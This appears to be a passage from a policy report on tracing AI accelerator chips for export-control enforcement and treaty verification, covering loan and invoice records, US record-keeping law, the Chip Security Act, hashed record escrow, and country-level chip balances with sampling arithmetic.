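Network card counts provide a rough check on the number of accelerators. A separate inventory for the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards. AI servers of this generation commonly use one card per accelerator, so the inventory suggests roughly 10,000 accelerators. Century Litong's 512 leased servers would hold only 4,096 if each had eight accelerators. Some cards may be spares or belong to storage machines, but the size of the gap suggests that the site had, or expected, many accelerators that don't appear in these leases.

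The register covers only hardware that somebody has used to raise money. Even if all 764 items were servers with eight accelerators each, they would hold about 6,100 accelerators. Counting each as one H100, that is less than 1% of the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling. According to Faisal, Chinese media have described the Shanghai site as large enough for up to 800,000 servers. A site's planned size is a poor guide to what it contains, but 764 servers would be a tiny part of a site that large.

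### Invoices, tenders and company reports

Another accidental disclosure became public in April 2026. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents out AI servers, had applied for bank loans and given a credit agency redacted invoices as evidence of its collateral. Most of the invoices described the servers in general terms, but two, from May and June 2025, listed the exact models. Those two covered 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers, which Sharetronic sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*.

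That makes 308 servers at about $300,000 each, with room for 2,464 accelerators. The invoices named the servers but not the chips. Super Micro's product page lists only the H100 and H200 for its model, and both have always needed an export licence for China. Dell's model can hold either of those chips or several others, including Nvidia's weaker H20.

Bloomberg noted that all these options were under US export controls on the invoice dates. But those dates show when Sharetronic sold the servers to its subsidiary, not when the servers entered China. The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, so the 32 Dell servers could have arrived lawfully a few months earlier. The Super Micro servers are much harder to explain innocently.

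Sharetronic says that it got its servers through legal channels and has no business relationship with Super Micro. Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales. Both statements could be true if Sharetronic bought the servers from resellers, in which case investigators would need to check the resellers' records. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the report in her June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, as one sign that Nvidia's cloud partners might be involved in diversion.

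Chinese public bodies also publish purchase contracts. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses these contracts to identify at least 56 restricted US-designed chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for about $1.7 million, or $30,000 each. The chips were often part of large orders that covered many products and suppliers, so a search for big purchases of accelerators would miss them. Regional resellers without an established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. A contract that names the reseller gives investigators a lead that loan filings often don't provide.

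Reuters reported in April 2024 that Chinese buyers had obtained restricted chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro servers after the controls tightened in November 2023, but it could not establish whether the resellers had bought them before then.

Company reports are usually better for showing who backs a data centre than for counting its chips. Lettall Electronic, Century Litong's parent, disclosed that it had guaranteed Century Litong's leasing agreements. Investors need to know this because Lettall would have to pay if Century Litong didn't. In 2023, Lettall had also named the Shanghai site as a location for Century Litong's server-rental business, so Reuters could check the address in the loan register against a document written for a different purpose.

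### What happens when borrowers know who is reading

These records are valuable largely because people wrote them for reasons unrelated to export controls. A bank wanted its loan repaid, and a university had to publish its contract. None of them had much reason to support an American seller's account of where its products went. A borrower might exaggerate the value of its servers, but it would gain little by inventing a Gigabyte serial number.

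The filings may become less useful now that reporters have used them. A borrower could describe its collateral as "computing equipment" or black out the model names, as Sharetronic did on most of its invoices. Chinese authorities could also restrict who may search the register. Several Chinese data companies already cut off foreign clients' access to some corporate records in 2023.

Lenders have a reason to resist vague descriptions. If a borrower goes bankrupt with 2,000 servers and two banks each hold a claim on "128 AI servers", the banks will have to argue about which machines are whose. Lenders will probably still record the details, but perhaps in a private annex to the loan contract, which a Chinese court could obtain but a foreign reporter or investigator could not.

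Coverage would be uneven even if every record stayed open. A small rental company that borrows heavily is much more likely to appear in the loan register than a large technology group that pays cash, and a private company, unlike a university, needn't publish its purchases. The servers in the register are therefore not a random sample, and scaling them up to a national total would be a mistake. A serial number in a filing is a strong lead, but a company's absence from the register shows only that nobody registered a claim on its servers.

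## What the law makes firms keep, and who may see it

Bloomberg could trace the Shanghai rack because a lender happened to record its serial number. A treaty inspector can't rely on such luck, and would want records that firms must keep and outsiders may read. US law requires exporters to keep many records about each shipment, but very few firms have to record where the chips are now.

### Records that US exporters must keep

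Part 762 of the US export regulations lists the records an exporter must keep. The list published by BIS includes contracts, correspondence, notes, account books, financial records and export control documents such as licences. It also covers any other record of the transaction that the firm has made or obtained.

A server maker that lists the accelerators in each server probably has to keep the list once it exports the server, but Part 762 doesn't require it to make one. Exporters must keep the serial number, make, model and calibre of certain firearms, but there is no equivalent requirement for accelerators. A reseller that ships 125 AI servers and records only "125 servers" has therefore not broken this rule. BIS could add a similar requirement for accelerators with little extra work for server makers, which already scan the serial numbers.

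BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* requires firms to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, which include the export itself and any later re-export or diversion that the firm knows about. An exporter that knows less about its customers may therefore be free to destroy its records sooner. A firm that exported an A100 in March 2021 and heard nothing more about it could lawfully have destroyed the records in March 2026. If it had found out that the buyer resold the chip abroad in 2024, it would have to keep them until 2029.

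Once BIS or another agency has asked for a record, even informally, the firm needs written permission to destroy it, however old it is. The Commerce Department's request to Nvidia in May 2025 should therefore have protected the Megaspeed records it covered, but it would not have protected the files of a server maker that nobody had contacted.

These duties cover exports and re-exports. If a Californian server maker sells to a data centre in Texas, both firms will keep invoices for tax purposes, but Part 762 generally doesn't apply to the sale.

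### Export filings

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder normally files details of the shipment through the government's online Automated Export System. The filing names the exporter and the consignee, the party due to receive the goods. It also gives the destination country, port, date, carrier, quantity, value, weight, tariff code, description and any licence number. The exporter must state whether the consignee is a reseller or will use the goods itself. The filing has no field for an accelerator's serial number, although it does have one for a used car's identification number.

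Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read the filings. The parties to the shipment, including the exporter, the foreign buyer and the carrier, must also keep their own documents for five years from the date of export, according to CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*. They must do so even if the Census Bureau has a copy. Anyone trying to change a shipment's history later would therefore have to alter records held by several parties, but this does not stop a smuggler who lied in all of them from the start.

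US export filings cover only goods that leave the United States. A rack built in Taiwan and flown straight to Malaysia may need a US licence, but it won't appear in those filings. Taiwan's customs service would have the export record.

### Why exporters don't keep a running inventory

Export records show the total a firm has shipped to a site, which can differ a lot from what the site now holds. Suppose an exporter sends 1,000 accelerators to a data centre in March and 500 in June. In August the data centre moves 300 of them to another site and scraps 20. The exporter's records still show 1,500, but only 1,180 remain in the building. To keep its records up to date, the exporter would need the customer to report every such change, even though the customer no longer has any obligation to it.

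BIS requires data centres to keep an inventory log in one scheme, the Data Center Validated End User programme, which it opened in 2024. Once BIS approves a foreign data centre's application, suppliers can ship controlled chips there without a separate licence for each order. In return, the data centre has to keep the log, report to BIS twice a year and accept visits from US officials.

BIS can impose these duties because the data centre gets something valuable in exchange and controls the machines it has to count. An ordinary exporter doesn't have the machines and usually has no right to enter the building that houses them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the inventory duty to other data centres. The logs would be more useful than the six-monthly reports, because chips can be diverted between reports; the busiest stretch of the alleged Super Micro scheme lasted about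 three weeks.

The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will push more data centres to keep a tally, though of customers rather than chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule's threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network. An operator that rents 300 H100s at each of three linked sites to companies with Chinese parents has passed the threshold of about 760, although no single site has. The operator can only know this if somebody keeps a running total by customer. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible export restrictions.

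BIS will also receive some data on buyers it trusts, because US-headquartered companies are exempt from the rule's new licence requirement only if the exporter reports the sale. The details could still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also amends the parts of BIS's regulations that cover record-keeping and approved data centres, so older copies of those parts are out of date.

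### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips after the sale. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill defines this term broadly, so the mechanism need not be built into the hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, under which "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination would count. Other options include location signals from the chip and statements by the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

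The Commerce Department would choose among these methods, and its choice matters more than whether the bill passes. Signed location signals would give BIS fresh evidence about every connected chip, while company statements would add paperwork of a kind that smugglers already complete.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a data centre could move hardware before the auditors arrive. This seems right, given the replicas allegedly prepared at Company-1's warehouse for an expected visit. The wording still allows the Commerce Department to choose surprise visits.

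The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Later that month, it decided to require tracking software at foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

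In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other China measures into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the resulting duty as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Faisal also notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not done so by early December. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so the first new records might not exist until the end of 2027. The requirement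 might not cover chips exported before then.

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

Some of the most demanding record duties apply to lawful sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that made H200 licences possible, requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, so someone other than the seller would have a record of each shipment's contents. According to the Federal Register, the Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

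A seller also has to count its US sales of that chip to show that it has stayed within the cap of half the US volume. Hardly any other export rule requires this, and US treaty partners would very much like to see such a count.

The conditions are producing few records because, as Faisal reports, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

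### After the December hearings

The Senate hearing on 3 December has so far led to demands for existing records rather than a duty to create new ones. Scott said in his opening statement that he would demand that Nvidia preserve everything relevant, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A demand to Nvidia doesn't bind Gigabyte or a reseller in Johor, whose files are more likely than Nvidia's to identify the next buyer.

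The committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and senators discussed summoning Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lutnick's department could be the more useful source because it holds licence applications and export filings from many companies.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

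General company and accounting law requires firms to keep invoices for at least five years in Singapore and seven in Malaysia. Taiwan requires five years for vouchers such as invoices and ten for account books. A Malaysian buyer may still have to keep an invoice two years after its American supplier was free to destroy its copy. These rules cover accounts, so they don't require a company to record the serial numbers of what it bought.

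Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore differ more in what their governments collect. Taiwan licenses exports of strategic high-tech goods, so its trade authority may have end-user documents for exported servers. Malaysia has required permits for AI chips leaving the country only since July 2025. Singapore has customs declarations, but its police found that these prove little without records from the countries that sent and received the goods.

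### What keeps the records at home

A treaty body would have no automatic right to see these records. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Export filings have similar protection. An administration might be able to use the national interest exception to share data with inspectors. But a treaty would need its own legislation, because the next Secretary could reverse that decision.

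The companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anyone with Nvidia's full sales file could work out how many accelerators each large AI company has bought, what it paid and how soon it will get more. Rivals and foreign intelligence services would pay a lot for that information. A list with addresses would also be useful to a saboteur. Federal employees who leak a company's trade secrets can go to prison, but that law doesn't cover an inspector employed by an international body in Vienna.

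Sales contracts often also contain confidentiality clauses, which usually allow a company to disclose whatever the law requires. But a request from a treaty body has no legal force in Malaysia unless the country's parliament grants it. Without that, a server maker that answered the request could breach its contract with its customer.

Records held abroad are even harder to get. An American court can order a company to produce files that its foreign subsidiary holds, but the subsidiary's own government may forbid the subsidiary to hand them over. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An independent foreign reseller has no American parent that a court could order to produce its records, so American authorities would need help from the reseller's government.

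The reports that US exporters must already keep under Part 762 include some on conventional arms and on chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government uses these to meet its own reporting commitments to other states. Companies accept this partly because the figures passed on are limited and go through officials rather than straight to foreign readers. An AI treaty would need more detail, because inspectors couldn't use a national total to check the chips in a particular server room.

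### Letting inspectors see a sample

Countries could limit what international inspectors see by having their own authorities read everything and show the inspectors only part of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would partly work this way. Domestic law-enforcement and intelligence agencies would locate existing chips using supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Companies would deal mainly with their own government, which already has legal powers over them. International inspectors could open a random sample of the files and visit the sites named in them.

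The reporting would have to cover quite small buyers. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, and two ordinary AI servers hold 16. Many companies that buy on that scale go through resellers, whose records are often the least detailed in the supply chain.

Inspectors can learn little from a sample if the government can choose it or alter the files before handing them over. They therefore need to pick entries from a complete list that nobody can change afterwards, without being able to read the list. Cryptography makes this fairly simple.

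### Sealed fingerprints

Under this method, a firm deposits a digital fingerprint of each record with the treaty body but keeps the record. It makes the fingerprint with a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.

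Suppose a server maker has sold four servers, each with eight accelerators. It writes one line for each sale, adds a random number and calculates the fingerprint. The strings here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | What the server maker keeps | What the treaty body gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SV-2041, Thailand, random number 58213 | 9c41 |
| 2 | SV-2042, Thailand, random number 77106 | e07b |
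| 3 | SV-2043, Malaysia, random number 30954 | 41da |
| 4 | SV-2044, Brazil, random number 61882 | b836 |

The server maker deposits the right-hand column in January. In June the inspectors pick entry 3, and the server maker sends them that line with its random number. The inspectors put the line through the same formula. If they get 41da, they know the server maker wrote "Malaysia" in January, and they can go there to look for SV-2043. If someone had since changed "Malaysia" to "Thailand", the strings would not match. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sales.

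Without the random number, an inspector with a laptop could try every combination of serial number and country until one produced 41da, because serial numbers often run in order and there are only about 200 countries. In practice, the random number would need to be far longer than five digits, or the inspector could guess it too.

Buyers could deposit fingerprints too. If the server maker printed the random number on the invoice and both firms used exactly the same format, the buyer's fingerprint for SV-2043 would also be 41da. The treaty body could then match the two deposits by computer without reading either record. Both firms would have to be careful, because a misplaced comma would cause a mismatch just as a false entry would.

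This method can't reveal a sale that the firm left out. If the server maker sold a fifth server without depositing a fingerprint for it, the four entries would still pass. To detect the missing sale, the inspectors would need a count from somebody else. For example, Nvidia's records might show that it sold this server maker 40 accelerators, when the four entries account for only 32.

In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar escrow for nuclear declarations, which would let a state commit to a full list of its weapons sites and reveal it one step at a time. Chip firms could start depositing fingerprints of their records before any treaty exists. Starting early would make it harder for them to tailor the records to an inspection, because they have little idea today what a future inspector would want to see.

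### When a government leans on its own firms

Sealing a record prevents later changes but does not make the record accurate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a "census" of existing chips based on chip makers' records and government registries. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips. But they warn that a government may be able to get companies under its control to falsify their records. A state that wanted a secret data centre could order a cloud company to leave 2,000 accelerators off its list before the company calculated any fingerprints.

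The seller also has a record, often in another country. If the cloud company declares 10,000 accelerators and a Taiwanese server maker's file shows 12,000 delivered, inspectors know to ask about the other 2,000. To hide the difference, the state would have to change the server maker's file, Taiwan's export declarations and the carrier's papers before the firms deposited fingerprints of their own records. It might bribe one clerk, but it can't give orders to all those firms.

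This reply is strong when the buyer and seller answer to governments that distrust each other. It is weaker when the buyer uses a front company abroad, because the two sets of records can match perfectly even though the servers are somewhere else. Company-1's purchases from Super Micro would have passed a comparison of invoices. Two friendly governments could also pressure both the buyer and the seller. And if honest mistakes normally make the two sides' files differ by 5%, a state could hide 500 accelerators out of 10,000 among the errors.

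The reply is weakest for chips that never cross a border. When a US data centre buys servers from an American maker, both firms are under US jurisdiction, and a Chinese inspector would have to rely on TSMC's production figures and whatever records Taiwan was willing to share. Huawei's accelerators would be even harder to check from outside China, since Chinese factories make most of them and Chinese companies use them. Foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment could say roughly how many wafers those factories can process, but not how many accelerators they produced, so inspectors would have to count the accelerators at the factory.

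## Counting a country's AI chips from commercial records

A shop works out how much stock it should have by adding up its deliveries and subtracting sales and breakages. An inspector with enough commercial records could do the same for a country's accelerators and compare the answer with the government's own list:

expected stock = new deliveries + transfers in − transfers out − retirements

gap = expected stock − declared stock

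A positive gap means the records point to more accelerators than the country has declared. The country may be hiding a data centre, or an invoice may be missing.

### Where each number comes from

The inspector starts with how many accelerators of each model the world has made. The designer paid for all of them, so its records should give the number, and the foundry's records should match. Memory provides another check. Most H100s contain five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a million of them need about five million stacks. Hiding some of the chips would therefore also require falsifying the memory makers' records. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) already converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and wafers they require and compares these amounts with world supply.

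Each chip model needs its own balance because some models are much more powerful than others. Researchers often convert chips into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure. On this measure, the 400 A100s in the Florida smuggling case were equivalent to 126 H100s, according to Epoch AI. The roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, were equivalent to about 250,000, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. One Blackwell therefore counts for about eight A100s. A government that listed 5,000 Blackwells as A100s would have the right number of chips but would understate their computing power by nearly 11,000 H100 equivalents.

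The inspector then counts deliveries to each country, mainly from server makers' delivery addresses, and checks the counts against customs data. Deliveries to all countries should add up to the number of chips sold. Suppose a designer has made 4 million chips of one model and has 100,000 unsold. If recorded deliveries add up to only 3.85 million, 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, and any country could have them.

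Every country has to count on the same date, or chips in transit will be counted twice or not at all. This can affect many chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An inspector could reasonably assign them to Hong Kong, to the mainland buyers or to neither, as long as every inspector followed the same rule.

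Transfers cover second-hand sales across borders, smuggling, and companies moving their own machines. A cloud company that sends 2,000 accelerators from its Irish data centre to its Spanish one sells nothing, so it issues no invoice. Since both countries are in the EU, it doesn't file a customs declaration either. The inspector would have to rely on the company's asset register.

Retirements are probably the worst documented. When Epoch AI estimated how many accelerators the American cloud company CoreWeave owns, it assumed that the company had retired about half of its 17,000 oldest chips during 2023. Failure rates alone aren't enough to estimate retirements, because operators also retire working chips to make room for better ones. A retired chip may also go to a new owner instead of being destroyed. A government could claim to have scrapped 5,000 accelerators and keep them, so inspectors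 should watch the destruction and note the serial numbers, or at least see the remains.

### A worked example

Norland is an invented country that has just joined a treaty. It makes no accelerators. Inspectors have put together the following figures, and they think each range has a 95% chance of containing the true number.

| Term | Best estimate | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deliveries | 200,000 | ± 6,000 | Server makers' files, customs data |
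| Transfers in | 12,000 | ± 5,000 | Import declarations, resellers' invoices |
| Transfers out | 15,000 | ± 4,000 | Export permits, asset registers |
| Retirements | 9,000 | ± 3,000 | Scrap certificates, repair records |
| Norland's declaration | 181,000 | ± 1,000 | Government list, with an allowance for mistakes |

The expected stock is 200,000 + 12,000 − 15,000 − 9,000 = 188,000, which is 7,000 more than Norland declared.

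If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. The usual way to combine them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

√(6,000² + 5,000² + 4,000² + 3,000² + 1,000²) ≈ 9,300

The gap is therefore 7,000 ± 9,300. Norland may be honest, since the gap could be zero, but it could also be hiding about 16,300 accelerators. Even if it had declared exactly 188,000, it could still have about 9,300 that aren't on its list.

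That calculation understates how many accelerators a cheating government could hide, because the errors won't be independent. The government could smuggle accelerators in, issue export permits for servers that never leave and sign scrap certificates for working machines. All of these make the expected stock too low. In the worst case the errors add up to 19,000, and Norland could be hiding 26,000 accelerators.

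Even if sales files gave the inspectors exact delivery numbers, the combined error would fall only from 9,300 to about 7,100, because transfers and retirements would still be uncertain. Records of transfers and retirements are mostly inside Norland, where the chip designers and server makers have little reason to track what happens.

### What the gap could hide

If the 16,300 accelerators were all Blackwells, they would amount to about 41,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 needs roughly 2,080 watts, including its share of the server and other computer equipment, so a single cluster of this size would need about 34 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images usually reveal data centres that large. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a state tries hard to hide it.

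It's useful to translate this into what the cluster could do. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Large training runs might achieve 40% of the H100's 989 trillion calculations a second. At this rate:

- 16 H100s would take five years to reach the limit.
- 1,000 would take about a month.
- 41,000 would take less than a day.

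The five years help explain why Scher and colleagues are willing to leave up to 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. But Norland's possible hidden cluster could break the limit before anyone could arrange an inspection.

Suppose the treaty required inspectors to be sure that Norland was hiding no more than 1,000 H100 equivalents. That is 400 Blackwells, or about 0.2% of the expected stock. None of the commercial records in the example are nearly this accurate, and real ones may well be worse. Inspectors could still use the calculation to decide which countries and chip models to look at first. But to find a few hundred hidden chips, they would need informants, electricity data and searches of buildings.

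Satellites and the balance partly complement each other, because the balance limits how many hidden chips there can be in total and satellites limit how many can safely be in one place. Norland could split 41,000 H100 equivalents among 41 ordinary-looking buildings, but it would then need more people, any of whom could reveal the secret, and training one model across that many sites is harder.

### How much outsiders can trace now

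Nobody has published an inventory like Norland's for a real country. The closest is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's accelerators, which Koopmanschap and Barten used for the totals given earlier. Of 20.2 million accelerators, 15.7 million had a known owner, 1.12 million had Chinese owners and 3.36 million had other owners.

The 20.2 million and 1.12 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten report are almost certainly H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total for the leading designers as 20 million H100 equivalents. *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter, quotes an Epoch AI figure of roughly 1.16 million H100 equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, which is very close to the 1.12 million. The number of physical chips is different, so an inspector trying to find 20.2 million serial numbers would have the wrong target.

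The same confusion affects figures for smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 466,000 physical chips, which is equivalent to 660,000 H100s in its central estimate. The H100-equivalent figure is higher mainly because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

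Only seven companies seem to hold the 15.7 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 14.3 million at the end of 2025, or 71% of its overall total. CoreWeave had around 850,000, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had around 550,000.

Epoch AI estimated the large cloud companies' chip holdings from revenue and spending figures, without tracking any chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said that about half its data-centre revenue came from a few very large customers, and financial analysts estimated how much each of them spent. Epoch AI then adjusted the shares to fit the companies' reported capital spending. It assigned Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta about 13%, and Amazon and Google about 9% each. xAI's 550,000 H100 equivalents are around 3% of what Nvidia has sold since 2022, so an error of one percentage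 point in a company's share of Nvidia's total sales would assign about 180,000 H100 equivalents to the wrong owner.

CoreWeave publishes enough for a better estimate. It reported 53,000 accelerators and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, then 250,000 and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 accelerators it added therefore used about 1,472 watts each. In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI used the power needs of each chip model to estimate that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 accelerators by the end of that year. An inspector could use this method to check a site's declared chip count. A site that declared 10,000 H100s should need about 15 megawatts for its computers, so one that drew 30 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

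A calculation error can involve as many chips as a hidden cluster. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips when calculating how many belonged to other owners. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this inflated the world total by around 1 million H100 equivalents, or about 5%. Outsiders could find and fix the mistake because Epoch AI publishes its data and code. A treaty body with confidential records would have fewer people checking its calculations.

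Most of the 3.36 million with other owners is Nvidia hardware. Smaller cloud companies may own most of it, though nobody has a full list. Some belongs to national computing projects, and some to companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100 equivalents for training in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this hardware and of the Chinese share, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

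That limit holds only if the known owners are honest and the estimates of their holdings are right. A government could hide a cluster belonging to one of its own large cloud companies, and those chips would already be counted among the 15.7 million. A million H100 equivalents is also far too many to be reassuring, since 1,000 could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in a month.

The figures are also a year old, and the stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of the world's total nine months earlier.

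### The owner and the place

Epoch AI does not include location in its ownership figures and notes that American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad. Its separate catalogue of large sites accounted for 15% of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents. At least 12.7 million therefore have a known owner but are not in any building in the catalogue. Many will be in well-known data centres that Epoch AI has not yet measured. Still, an inspector cannot work out which buildings to visit from an ownership figure such as "Microsoft, 3 million".

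The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a register of owners would list very few chips under their names. That would be a serious gap for a treaty that restricts the training of advanced models, though cloud companies' customer accounts could fill it.

Newer estimates cover location, including an explorer that Epoch AI published in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made by China itself. Seven American companies own 78% of the total. The gap between 72% and 78% suggests that a noticeable amount of American-owned hardware is abroad, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

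The ownership data provide a check on the Chinese figure. Chinese companies' 1.12 million H100 equivalents and the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones add up to nearly 9% of 20.2 million, close to the customs-based 10%. This match is weak evidence, because any smuggling figure in Epoch AI's range would put the sum between 7% and 13%, making a result near 10% likely anyway.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates China's computing power at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The estimate adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented remotely. Including chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet raises the total. That makes sense for estimating what Chinese companies can train, but an inventory of chips in China should leave those chips out, because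 any in Malaysia would be counted twice if Malaysia's inventory included them too.

The width of the range, 3 million H100 equivalents, is perhaps the most useful part, because it is roughly the uncertainty that public information leaves. A real inventory with access to company files should produce a much narrower range.

### Asking to see 150 chips

Inspectors can test Norland's declaration without looking at all 181,000 accelerators. They choose 150 serial numbers at random from the list and ask to see those chips. If 2% of the listed chips are missing, each chosen chip has a 98% chance of being there. The chance that all 150 are there is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

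The number of chips in a country hardly affects how many inspectors need to sample. A sample of 150 works about as well for 10 million accelerators as for 10,000. The required sample depends much more on the share of chips that is missing. Dividing three by the smallest share worth detecting gives the approximate sample needed for a 95% chance of catching a loss of that size. For a loss of 0.2%, inspectors would need to check about 1,500 chips. The worked example allowed for 1,000 mistakes in Norland's declaration, and even to support that assumption, inspectors would have to check about 540 chips and find every one.

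The inspectors must choose the chips one by one. Checking all the serial numbers in two racks of 72 would be much quicker, but the inspectors would be choosing only two racks, not 144 separate chips. If a smuggler had taken 2% of the racks, they would have about a 4% chance of finding out.

They also need a way to handle honest mistakes. If 1% of Norland's entries are wrong because technicians swapped chips and forgot to update the list, an honest Norland would still have a 78% chance of failing a test that allowed no missing chips. It would be better to ask the operator about each missing chip. The operator might produce a repair ticket, and the inspectors could then look for the replacement. Finding a few missing chips in a sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many are missing overall. If 2 out of 150 were missing, the best estimate for all of Norland would be 2,400 missing chips,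 but the true number could easily be anywhere from 300 to 8,600.

All this assumes that inspectors can tell a working accelerator from a fake. The replicas staged in the Super Micro case show that this isn't a safe assumption.

The larger weakness is that the inspectors choose chips from a list, so they can find that a listed chip is missing but can't select one that was never listed. Auditors partly solve this by also picking machines in the room and asking to see their entries in the books. In Norland's declared data centres, this would catch a server that had come from another country without any paperwork, but it would miss anything in a building that Norland had not declared, because the inspectors wouldn't go there.

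### Missing in one country, extra in another

When a server is diverted, the country where it should be has fewer chips than the records show, and the country where it ends up has more. Checking a sample of the listed servers will reveal the shortfall fairly easily, but the surplus is usually what matters for a treaty.

Suppose inspectors conclude from a sample that 2,000 accelerators have left Norland. In neighbouring Estmark, other inspectors check serial numbers in the data centres against the sales files and find 1,200 accelerators that server makers had delivered to Norland. The two teams will know that 800 are still missing only if they compare their results. Otherwise Norland will look careless, Estmark will appear to have a clerical problem, and nobody will look for the 800. A treaty body would therefore have to calculate the balances for all countries together, using one list of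 serial numbers.

Customs data can already provide a crude version of this comparison. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference fits the theory that smugglers hid the goods when they left Malaysia but had no need to hide them in China, where importing them is legal.

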